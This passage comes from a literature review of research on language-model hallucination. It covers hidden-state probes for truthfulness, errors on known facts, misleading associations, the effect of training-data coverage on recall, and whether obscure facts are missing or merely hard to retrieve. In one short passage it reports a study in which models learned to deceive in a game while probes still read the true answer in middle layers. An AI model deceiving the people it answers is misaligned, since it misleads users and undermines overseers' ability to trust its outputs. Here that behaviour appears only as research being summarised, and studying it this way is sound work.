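Luo and colleagues also blocked attention to part of the question, but they recorded whether a probe's classification of a fixed answer changed, not how far the model's output probabilities moved. Their experiment tests whether the probe's classification depends on the question, while the experiment by Cheang and colleagues tests whether the model's choice of answer depends on the subject. An answer can therefore fall into one of four groups: both dependences, only the first, only the second, or neither.

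| | Probe's verdict flips | Probe's verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Answer depends strongly on the subject | The probe may detect recall, or a match between question and answer | The probe may use evidence in the answer, or recall may still be visible from a restated question |
| Answer depends weakly on the subject | The probe may use the question's difficulty or the requested property | The probe may use evidence in the answer, or return a default verdict |

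Neither study applied both tests to the same answers, so nobody knows how many would fall into each group. The blocks also differ, because Luo and colleagues hid the requested property as well as the subject. A model that fabricates "Paris" for every unfamiliar name may rely on the property alone.

If probes mainly detect recall, that alone could produce much of the pattern Luo and colleagues found, though a default verdict could also produce it. Such a probe would accept "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace because the answer came from a strong association, and blocking the question would hide the signs of recall and flip the verdict. Both "Chicago" and the correct answer, "Honolulu", would then count as question-anchored, while most fabrications would count as answer-anchored. Llama's correct answers and associated hallucinations total 4,912, of which 71% are correct, so a probe that accepted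 exactly these would appear quite accurate.

If the signal at the answer tokens is genuine, on the other hand, then Cheang and colleagues underestimated how much can be detected from hidden states. Their best probe appears to use the last token of the prompt, as the rest of their analysis does, before the model has written any answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the exact answer token. Still, it's hard to see what evidence the word "Chicago" alone could supply, since it is a familiar name and, as the prompt requires, a city. A full sentence that restates the claim would give the model more to check.

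### Errors on facts the model knows

An associated hallucination doesn't show that the model has stored the right answer. A model might link Obama to Chicago but not to Honolulu, where he was born. To show that a model erred despite having stored the right answer, researchers need to get that answer from the same model in some other way.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested what three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters knew by asking each model the same questions six times. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if all six were wrong. The models knew about 66% of the TriviaQA facts and 31% to 35% of those in Natural Questions, and very few facts got a mix of correct and wrong answers.

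They then asked about the known facts with a different introduction. Some introductions requested accuracy, and others imitated a hesitant user or resembled ordinary instructions to an assistant. The models got 4% to 14% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model, dataset and style. Llama 3.1 8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

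Simhi and colleagues tested the distinction between known and unknown facts by steering the models' attention heads towards the activity typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. Since steering adds no facts, the difference suggests that the labels reflect what the models know. But steering left most errors on known facts uncorrected, so the result is weak evidence about any individual answer.

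Some of these errors might occur because the model is uncertain between two answers. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty using the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second-ranked token, and the variation in meaning between sampled answers. Models made between 9% and 43% of their errors on known facts with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These high-certainty errors recurred across differently worded prompts more often than random samples of errors did, so they are unlikely to be noise.

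A second way to check what a model knows is to ask for the relevant facts separately. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a career that fits both, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. A model may still answer "Einstein" because it associates him so strongly with relativity. Two further questions test whether the model knows if the deciding fact is true of each scientist.

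| Model and setting | Error rate, all questions | Error rate, both facts known | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
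| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

The middle column is a better guide than the last, which is high partly because the models knew both facts for most of the questions. DeepSeek without reasoning got about a third of the questions wrong when it knew both facts, whereas Gemini almost never did. (Gemini helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.) Thinking longer helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, so they could compare the two people when given the facts.

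In every setting, the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so the errors were not simply a preference for the more famous name. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models are misled by an association between a person and a specific attribute, such as an award or institution, though they could not observe this inside the commercial models.

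### Finding the misleading association

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for these associations in open models by removing words from the same kind of question. In their example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, possibly because it connects him more strongly with the record label.

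They measured the influence of each keyword by replacing its input vectors with an average vector:

margin = score of wrong answer − score of right answer

influence = margin with the keyword − margin without it

The score is the log-probability of the answer, averaged over its tokens. Individual keywords had a similarly large influence in correct answers (0.50 on average, ignoring the sign) and wrong ones (0.45), so strong associations are a normal part of answering. Two keywords pulled towards opposite answers more often in wrong answers (19.3% of pairs) than in correct ones (13.7%).

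To test whether frequency can create such a pull, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three models on facts about them. They varied how much more often the text linked a shared fact to one person than to the other. All three models came to favour the person linked to the fact more often, but by very different amounts. The preference grew from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3 but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2.

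They also used the keywords to detect errors, by removing the most influential keyword and measuring the influence of the remaining ones. If "Warner Bros. Records" had caused the error, removing it should make the information about the All-Stars more influential and move the model towards Stewart. If the model was right because of the All-Stars, removing that clue should just leave it without a clear answer. A classifier trained on these changes had an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B on questions whose facts the model had learned. The three detectors based on internal activity scored 0.57 to 0.73 on the same questions.

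This result qualifies the claim that associated errors look like correct answers inside the model. The two may look much the same in a single pass, but the model reacts differently to a missing word in each case. However, the method needs a rival answer for comparison and many passes through the model, and on mathematics problems it scored only 0.75, below the best hidden-state detector's 0.81.

Tong and colleagues distinguish errors due to a distracting association from errors in which the model has learned something false. By their labels, distraction explained 57% of errors on the scientist questions whose facts the model knew, but only 11% of errors on TriviaQA, where false knowledge explained 48%. The labels are rough, since they attribute 15% of errors on the scientist questions to a lack of knowledge, even though Tong and colleagues had selected those questions because the model knew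 the facts.

### Truth or recall

Probes can separate true from false statements very well, which gives some support to the view that hidden states encode truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain statements still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen3 8B. Plausibility alone may not explain this, because a second probe, trained to tell falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed from other falsehoods, relied on a nearly unrelated direction in the hidden states. The paper still warns that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood.

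Aiersilan's small test on TruthfulQA is harder to reconcile with the recall account, because the probes separated correct answers from common misconceptions, which a model should associate strongly with the question. But when Hu and colleagues tried a similar detector on the scientist questions, it scored 0.65 overall and 0.73 where Llama knew both facts, so it did not reliably detect the wrong choice between two familiar people.

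Another reply is that a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. When a model answers honestly, its answer is usually true, so a probe trained on such cases could be tracking either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a game in which models learned to deceive. Some probes trained only on cooperative exchanges indicated the true answer in middle layers and the opposite in later ones. Cheang and colleagues took their last-token state from the final layer, where the chosen output might already have replaced a truth signal. Because they trained on the errors they were trying to detect, a probe could have learned a reversed signal, but not one that was no longer present in that layer.

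Simhi and colleagues' work on known facts provides the best evidence from a model's own errors that probes detect truth. They probed the final answer token at layer 15, and a probe trained on one style of prompt lost less than 5 points when distinguishing errors from correct answers in another style. The model was uncertain when it made many of these errors, so the probe might have detected hesitation. However, when they used probes to decide when a model should abstain, the probes did almost as well on high-certainty errors as on errors in general, while methods based on certainty did much worse. So the probes must have used something other than the model's confidence.

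A probe that predicts wrong answers could be detecting the strength of recall or just the difficulty of the question. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) predicted a model's failures from how often five other models failed on the same question. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own hidden states. Much of what makes an answer predictable is evidently common to many models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar overlap in probes. Across pairs of models drawn from 15, both probes accepted 9.1% of false claims, while both models accepted 13.3% when asked for yes-or-no answers. The probes were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.28 between models, slightly above the 0.25 for the answers. Either shared associations from similar training text or claims that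 are hard for every model would produce this overlap.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) cites work by Cheang and colleagues as agreeing with the view that internal signals reflect familiarity rather than truth. In the two models for which the paper reports controlling for page views and subject type, a familiarity score still predicted errors. A probe can thus gain predictive power from familiarity alone, beyond what a popularity count provides.

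Hidden states can also contain the correct answer without marking the chosen answer as false. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined PopQA questions for which eight models ranked the wrong first token highest. In 27% to 31% of these failures, a trained probe using the middle layers could pick the right token out of a set of plausible alternatives. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%. But the main probe tests for an answer the researchers already know, whereas a truthfulness signal would have to work without that knowledge.

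The prompts from *HACK* could provide a cleaner test. Simhi and colleagues compared errors with correct answers to different questions, but their method also yields pairs in which the same model answers the same question correctly after one introduction and wrongly after another. The subject's popularity and the question's difficulty are therefore identical within each pair. Researchers could keep the pairs in which both answers are confident and both depend strongly on the subject, as measured by Cheang and colleagues' attention-blocking method. If a probe still ranked the correct answer higher, recall strength could not explain the ranking.

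## How training-data coverage shapes what a model can recall

A language model learns its associations, right or wrong, from its training text. Training-data coverage, or how often and in how many forms a fact or its subject appears in that text, affects what the model can recall. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) attribute part of this effect to the way training updates a model's parameters. Each appearance of a fact adjusts them a little, so the expected adjustment is proportional to the fact's frequency. A rare fact produces few adjustments, and later training on common text can overwrite them.

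Their survey also notes that researchers have no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. A fact can be rare because few people write in the language concerned, because only specialists discuss it, or because it is very recent. Most studies measure rarity by counting something, and their results depend on what they count.

### Counting relevant documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' answers with their training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they treated every document that mentions both Dante and Florence as relevant. Finding these documents required software that links each name to a database entry. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

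BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training text contained about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. Accuracy rose similarly for other models and on Natural Questions. But the document counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information. Ten relevant documents may therefore include only three or four that give the answer.

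Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The annotators had the necessary text in front of them, so their results show that the questions were easy to understand but don't measure how easy the answers were to remember.

In a stronger test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency range, deleted all the relevant documents, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that originally had only a few, so there was little accuracy to lose.

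The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. This made it slightly worse overall, though probably not enough to explain the large losses. The experiment is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy. It doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if the number of documents fell from 10,000 to 1,000, because the researchers deleted all of them.

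### Larger models and rare facts

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues tested ten models on PopQA. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Size mainly improved answers about popular subjects. On those 4,000 questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and one with 20 billion scored 16%. Popularity made no difference on questions that asked for a country, which models can often guess from a name.

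Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models did steadily better on rare facts. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. But it rose so slowly that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people who had the text in front of them. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example.) The two findings are compatible, because such a slow rise would hardly be visible between 6 and 20 billion parameters.

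Such extrapolations also assume that only model size changes. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) compared small open models on PopQA. Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, answered 8.7% of the questions correctly, while OLMo 2, a newer model with 1 billion, answered 13.9%. Since OLMo 2 is smaller, its lead must come from its training or design.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more training text would fix poor recall of rare facts, because different collections of text cover much the same facts. They ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections. The rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with one another, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

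Popularity doesn't guarantee recall. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) divided entities into popular, intermediate and obscure groups, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from each group to the next. Even for the popular group, its accuracy was only 48% on questions from a broad range of subjects.

### Model size and topic frequency in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and coverage in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. These ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database of publications, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references, and an automated service checked their titles, authors, years and other details. Each reference received a quality score from 0 to 1, combining the accuracy of these details with relevance to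 the topic.

Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = 1.48 log₁₀*P* + 0.46 log₁₀*S* − 5.19

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for coverage in the training text. The formula gives a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1 and steepest in the middle. Across the 384 combinations of model and topic, the formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds the other 18 points.

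A model needs roughly twice as many parameters to make up for a tenfold drop in coverage, *S*. That drop lowers z by 0.46, while a tenfold increase in parameters, *P*, raises z by 1.48. To restore z, log₁₀*P* has to rise by 0.46/1.48 = 0.31, which multiplies *P* by about 2.05.

| Parameters | Works on the topic | z | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 100,000 | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| 70 billion | 10,000 | −0.62 | 0.35 |
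| 143 billion | 10,000 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

The factors multiply over larger gaps. Climate change has about 1.2 million works, and a model would have to be about 27 times larger to do as well on the topic with 32 works as the smaller model does on climate change.

Doubling a model's size makes up for about a tenfold drop in *S*, but *S* counts works on a topic, not mentions of a particular fact. Ten times as many papers on malaria prevention also bring new findings, so each existing paper gets less than ten times as many mentions. If mentions per fact grew only with the square root of *S*, a tenfold drop in mentions would correspond to a hundredfold drop in *S*, and a model would need about four times as many parameters to make up for it. Smith and colleagues assume some relationship of this kind but can't measure it, because they had no access to the training text of any model they tested.

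### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula reflects a theory of crowded storage. A model stores more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, and retrieving one concept also brings in interference from others. Random directions in *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so a larger model has less interference. If the signal for a concept grows as a power *b* of its training frequency *f*, the model recalls the concept when

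*f*ᵇ > 1/√*N*

Taking logarithms turns this into *b* log *f* + ½ log *N* > 0, which adds a frequency term to a size term, as the fitted formula does. Smith and colleagues also assume that *N* grows as a power of the parameter count, and *f* as a power of *S*. They can't test these assumptions separately with their data. They add the S-shaped curve because it keeps quality between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that other curves might fit too.

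The remaining 40% of the variation includes large differences between models of the same size. At 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 and Qwen3 scored 0.05. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45. Within single families, the size trend accounts for 74% to 94% of the variation, but each of these families contributes only three to six models.

The design may also exaggerate the effect of coverage. A model that has to list ten references on a topic with 32 works must name nearly a third of them, whereas on climate change it can choose its ten best-known papers from more than a million. Broad topics would therefore score higher even if the model remembered papers on broad and narrow topics equally well. Smith and colleagues recognise that *S* mixes the number of facts with how often each one appears.

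Larger models evidently recall less prominent papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters listed the same book by the political scientist Robert Dahl eight times with different years, and Qwen3 8B used "Smith" as a first author on all 24 topics.

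Even very large models have trouble with narrow topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published slopes give about 33 trillion, and both numbers are far outside the range of the data.

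(The lead author co-founded the company that runs the checking service. His co-authors carried out the reported comparison with human reviewers, which found 94% agreement. All the disagreements were real papers that the service had failed to confirm, so it did not pass any fabricated ones.)

A smaller study suggests that a model needs more coverage to recall some parts of a reference than others. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 produce 100 computer science references and checked them by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 mixed real and false details, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the 81 references analyzed, similarity to the real record rose by about 0.2 for every tenfold increase in citations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Titles and first authors were correct at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers,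 and the model had hardly learned publication years. The year normally appears alongside the title in a reference, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. Numbers may be harder to store because they can't be predicted from the rest of the reference.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved a limit that applies even to a model with perfect memory. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers a model that generates statements of fact at random, as a base model does when it continues text. The model is calibrated if, when statements are grouped by the probability it gives them, each group makes up the same share of the model's statements as of those in real text. For example, if the model generates statements from one group 5% of the time, that group must also make up 5% of the statements in real text.

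Such a model has to give some probability to facts missing from its training text, because new text will contain some of them. Researchers can estimate what share of new text they will make up by counting the training statements that appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If researchers remove one statement at random from the training text, it will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. So if 20% of the statements appeared once, about 20% of the statements in new text should be new.

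The model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. But it can't tell which of these are true, and for most kinds of fact the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. In outline, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of once-seen facts − miscalibration − sampling error − a term of order *K*/*U*

where *K* is the number of true facts and *U* the number of unseen statements, true or false.

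Suppose the training text contains 100,000 statements of people's dates of birth, and 20,000 of them, or 20%, appear once. The minimum error rate is this 20% minus the sampling error, the model's miscalibration, and a term that shrinks as the number of possible dates grows. With 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 3 × √(ln 80 / 100,000), or about 2 percentage points. The last term is tiny because a century has about 36,500 dates. If the model is perfectly calibrated, at least about 18% of the dates it generates will be wrong. With a miscalibration of 5 points, the minimum is about 13%.

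The proof assumes that the training statements are independent samples from the same distribution as new text, and that true facts are sparse among the possibilities. It also assumes that the training text contains no clues about which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely. *Innovation* (2026), which adds further lower bounds, describes a weaker version of this last assumption, in which an unseen statement's probability of being true can differ from the average by a limited factor. If clues made the true date of birth 100 times as likely as an average one, its probability would still be only about 0.3%.

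Kalai and Vempala also showed that the bound can't be much higher in general. They described an algorithm that memorises every training fact and mixes in random unseen statements at the right rate. It would be useless as a language model, but it is calibrated, and its hallucination rate is close to the share of facts that appear only once in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) extends the estimate of unseen facts to training data in which some responses are abstentions.

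Kalai and Vempala use the facts that appear once in the training text only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. Their algorithm recalls all the once-seen facts, so the result doesn't imply that models get those facts wrong. Real models do much worse than this algorithm. BLOOM answered only about a quarter of the questions with around ten relevant documents, so most of its errors on those questions concern facts that its training text probably contained.

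The assumption that facts are arbitrary is also often false. A surname suggests a nationality, and a year of death limits the possible years of birth. The more a model can infer from such clues, the weaker the bound becomes. Web text is also not a set of independent samples. If every fact in a collection were copied to a second site, no fact would appear exactly once and the bound would be zero, but new text would still contain facts the model had never seen.

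A developer can also avoid the bound by giving up calibration. A model that only repeats its training statements never hallucinates, but it gives unseen facts no probability and so is miscalibrated by 20 points in the example. Chat models that abstain aren't calibrated in this sense either. The bound therefore helps explain why base models fabricate but doesn't prove that every useful assistant must. The bound also applies to statements a model generates unprompted. People who ask mostly about obscure subjects could encounter a far higher error rate.

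### Four measures of coverage

Studies of coverage count different things, as the question about Dante's birthplace illustrates.

| Measure | What it counts for this question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to Dante's Wikipedia article | Same for every question about Dante |
| Entity count | Documents that mention Dante, or Florence | Most have nothing to do with his birth |
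| Co-occurrence | Documents that mention both | Some don't say that he was born there |
| Word sequences | Appearances of phrases such as "the poet Dante" | Misses the same fact in other words |

Co-occurrence is the best predictor of the four in the comparisons made so far. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention only the question's subject, or only the answer. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. These counts probably predict accuracy in general only because common names also appear together more often.

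Gottesman and colleagues confirmed this with models whose training text they knew completely. They trained twelve models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after marking every mention of more than 7 million entities, including indirect mentions. In an article on the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, "Buffalo" may mean the city or its football team, and "the team" means the football team. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views, and better than mentions of the subject or the answer alone.

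Searching for names as strings of letters is much less reliable. Gottesman and colleagues had another model judge samples of the retrieved passages. More than 97% of the passages found through their marks concerned the right entity, even for entities mentioned very often. The figure fell to 27% for a string search that ignored capitalization and included alternative names.

Luo and colleagues used page views to show that question-anchored answers tend to concern popular subjects. But page views are a weak measure of how well the training data covers a particular fact, and that coverage could affect the truthfulness signal differently than the subject's fame does.

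### Weak and missing effects

How often word sequences appear in the training data is a poor predictor of whether a model's answer is correct. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models and counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from questions and answers appeared there. On open trivia questions, the frequency of a question's sequences had an AUROC of about 0.6 for detecting hallucinations. The average probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens was a better predictor than sequence frequency on all three datasets.

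Combining the two helped a little. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of a small decision tree rose from 77.3% to 78.1%. On a version of Natural Questions it rose from 59% to 73%, but a simple cut-off on answer probability reached 64%, and the results varied a lot between runs. Some of the gain had nothing to do with knowledge, because one branch of the tree isolated 57 wrong replies, including some in which the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer.

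These results are less surprising given that the frequency of a question's wording is a poor substitute for the frequency of the fact. Common phrases such as "which two authors were" raise a question's frequency without indicating whether the model knows the fact, and rare phrases can lower it just as misleadingly. In the Natural Questions set, 44% of five-token sequences never appear in the training text, including some with ordinary wording. A model can evidently answer a question it has never encountered in that form.

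Familiar names might also help a model reason about a text that supplies all the necessary facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Wikipedia passages and on copies with invented names, dates and numbers. All nine were less accurate on the copies. For OLMo 3 7B Think, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.6%, but the study found no clear relationship between the size of the loss and how often the original names appeared in this model's training text (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03).

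This doesn't contradict the evidence on recall, because the models could find the answers in the passage. The test also covered a narrow range of subjects, because Tighidet and colleagues deliberately chose famous ones. They averaged the counts of all the names in a passage, which may hide the effect of a single important name. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute every advantage of familiar material to frequency.

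### Following facts through training

How often a fact appears in the training data doesn't fully determine whether a model learns it, even when researchers can count every mention. Gottesman and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and recorded which passages each training step used, so they could compare a model before and after it encountered a fact. Their largest model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times.

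The wording of passages that mention a fact may partly explain whether a model recalls it. Among facts that appeared more than ten times in the training data, those the model answered correctly had a higher share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". The difference was largest for the most frequent facts. This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether wording affects recall by replacing indirect mentions with names and training again.

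Experiments on unfamiliar names by Srinivas and colleagues and by Brzezinka suggest that hidden states also reflect coverage to some extent. But both studies compared groups of names that were far apart in frequency, so they don't show whether a probe could distinguish 50 mentions from 500, although BLOOM's accuracy more than doubled between about 10 and 10,000 relevant documents.

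## Whether obscure facts are missing or hard to reach

When a model gives a wrong answer about a rarely mentioned fact, it may never have stored the fact (an encoding failure), or it may have stored the fact but be unable to produce it (a recall failure). The wrong answer looks the same in either case. More training text or a larger model could fix an encoding failure, while a recall failure calls for a better way to retrieve facts the model has already stored.

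Two large studies suggest nearly opposite answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found that the strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan et al., 2026) found that five open models did not know 67% to 93% of a much larger set of facts, and argued that the knowledge was missing.

### Completing a passage and answering a question

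Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they gave it the start of the article, which names the band and its other members, and stopped just before "Bobby Paterson". A second version ended with a question about the bassist instead of an unfinished sentence.

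To test knowledge, they took the passage away. Two direct questions, worded differently, asked for the bassist, and two reverse questions asked for the band. The models answered everything eight times, and each question received a grade:

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

They define a fact as encoded if the model's grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tests, and as known if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. They always tested encoding without thinking (reasoning text before the answer), so that the model had less chance to work out the answer. They tested knowledge with and without thinking. The table gives percentages of facts for six of the models.

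| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, known directly | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.2 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts, but they also had more encoded facts that they could not recall. In the strongest models, recall failures far outnumbered encoding failures.

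The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and knowledge, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model passes any single test 90% of the time, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though the passage made no difference.

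The real results are not independent, but GPT-5's scores show that the rule matters. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions 82.9% of the time but all four questions only about 65% of the time. The passage tests require the same answer as the direct questions, so about 17% is a fairer estimate of its recall failures than 35%. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from facts that GPT-5 could give in one direction but not the other.

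When the strongest models missed rare facts, it was mainly because they failed to recall facts they had encoded. Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most viewed fifth of the articles, with rare facts, from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying these rates shows that it directly recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. The difference in encoding accounts for only three or four points of that 24-point gap.

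They suggest that recall gets worse when a question differs from the conditions in which the model learned the fact. Their results on wording don't fit this very well. They compared phrasings close to the source text with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. The amount of context and the direction of the question seem to matter more than its wording.

### Facts that open models could not answer

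Aijaz and colleagues collected 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and had a language model write one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact. Five other models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, answered each question eight times without a source passage. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were correct, as weak if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and otherwise as unknown.

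The share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, the share was at least 58% for every model. These figures are somewhat too high because the automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong. In a check on gpt-oss-120B, the grader wrongly rejected about 11% of answers and wrongly accepted 3%.

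To compare models, Aijaz and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones, hence the paper's title. But much of this contrast is arithmetic. Take 1,000 facts and two models that each know 100 of them, with 50 in common:

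known overlap = 50 / 150 = 0.33

unknown overlap = 850 / 950 = 0.89

In the study, the models' sets of known facts overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as independent sets of the same sizes would, while their sets of unknown facts overlapped only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much. Both ratios come from the same pattern of agreement, so models share unknown facts as well as known ones. One model's unknown facts were still a useful guide to another's, with a precision of 76% to 99%, 4 to 22 points better than calling every fact unknown.

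Before a model answered, a probe on its hidden state at the last token of the prompt could also separate known facts from facts that the model had missed all eight times. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Popularity alone scored 0.60 or less, and question length 0.58 or less, but other features of a question could also indicate its difficulty. The test was also easy because it left out all the facts between the known and the always missed.

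How often the models expressed doubt depended heavily on the language. Llama hedged in at least one of its eight answers for 51.5% of the unknown facts in Arabic and 5.0% in English. The figures were 70.1% and 21.4% for Qwen3.6 35B, and 5.5% and 0.1% for Gemma 4 12B.

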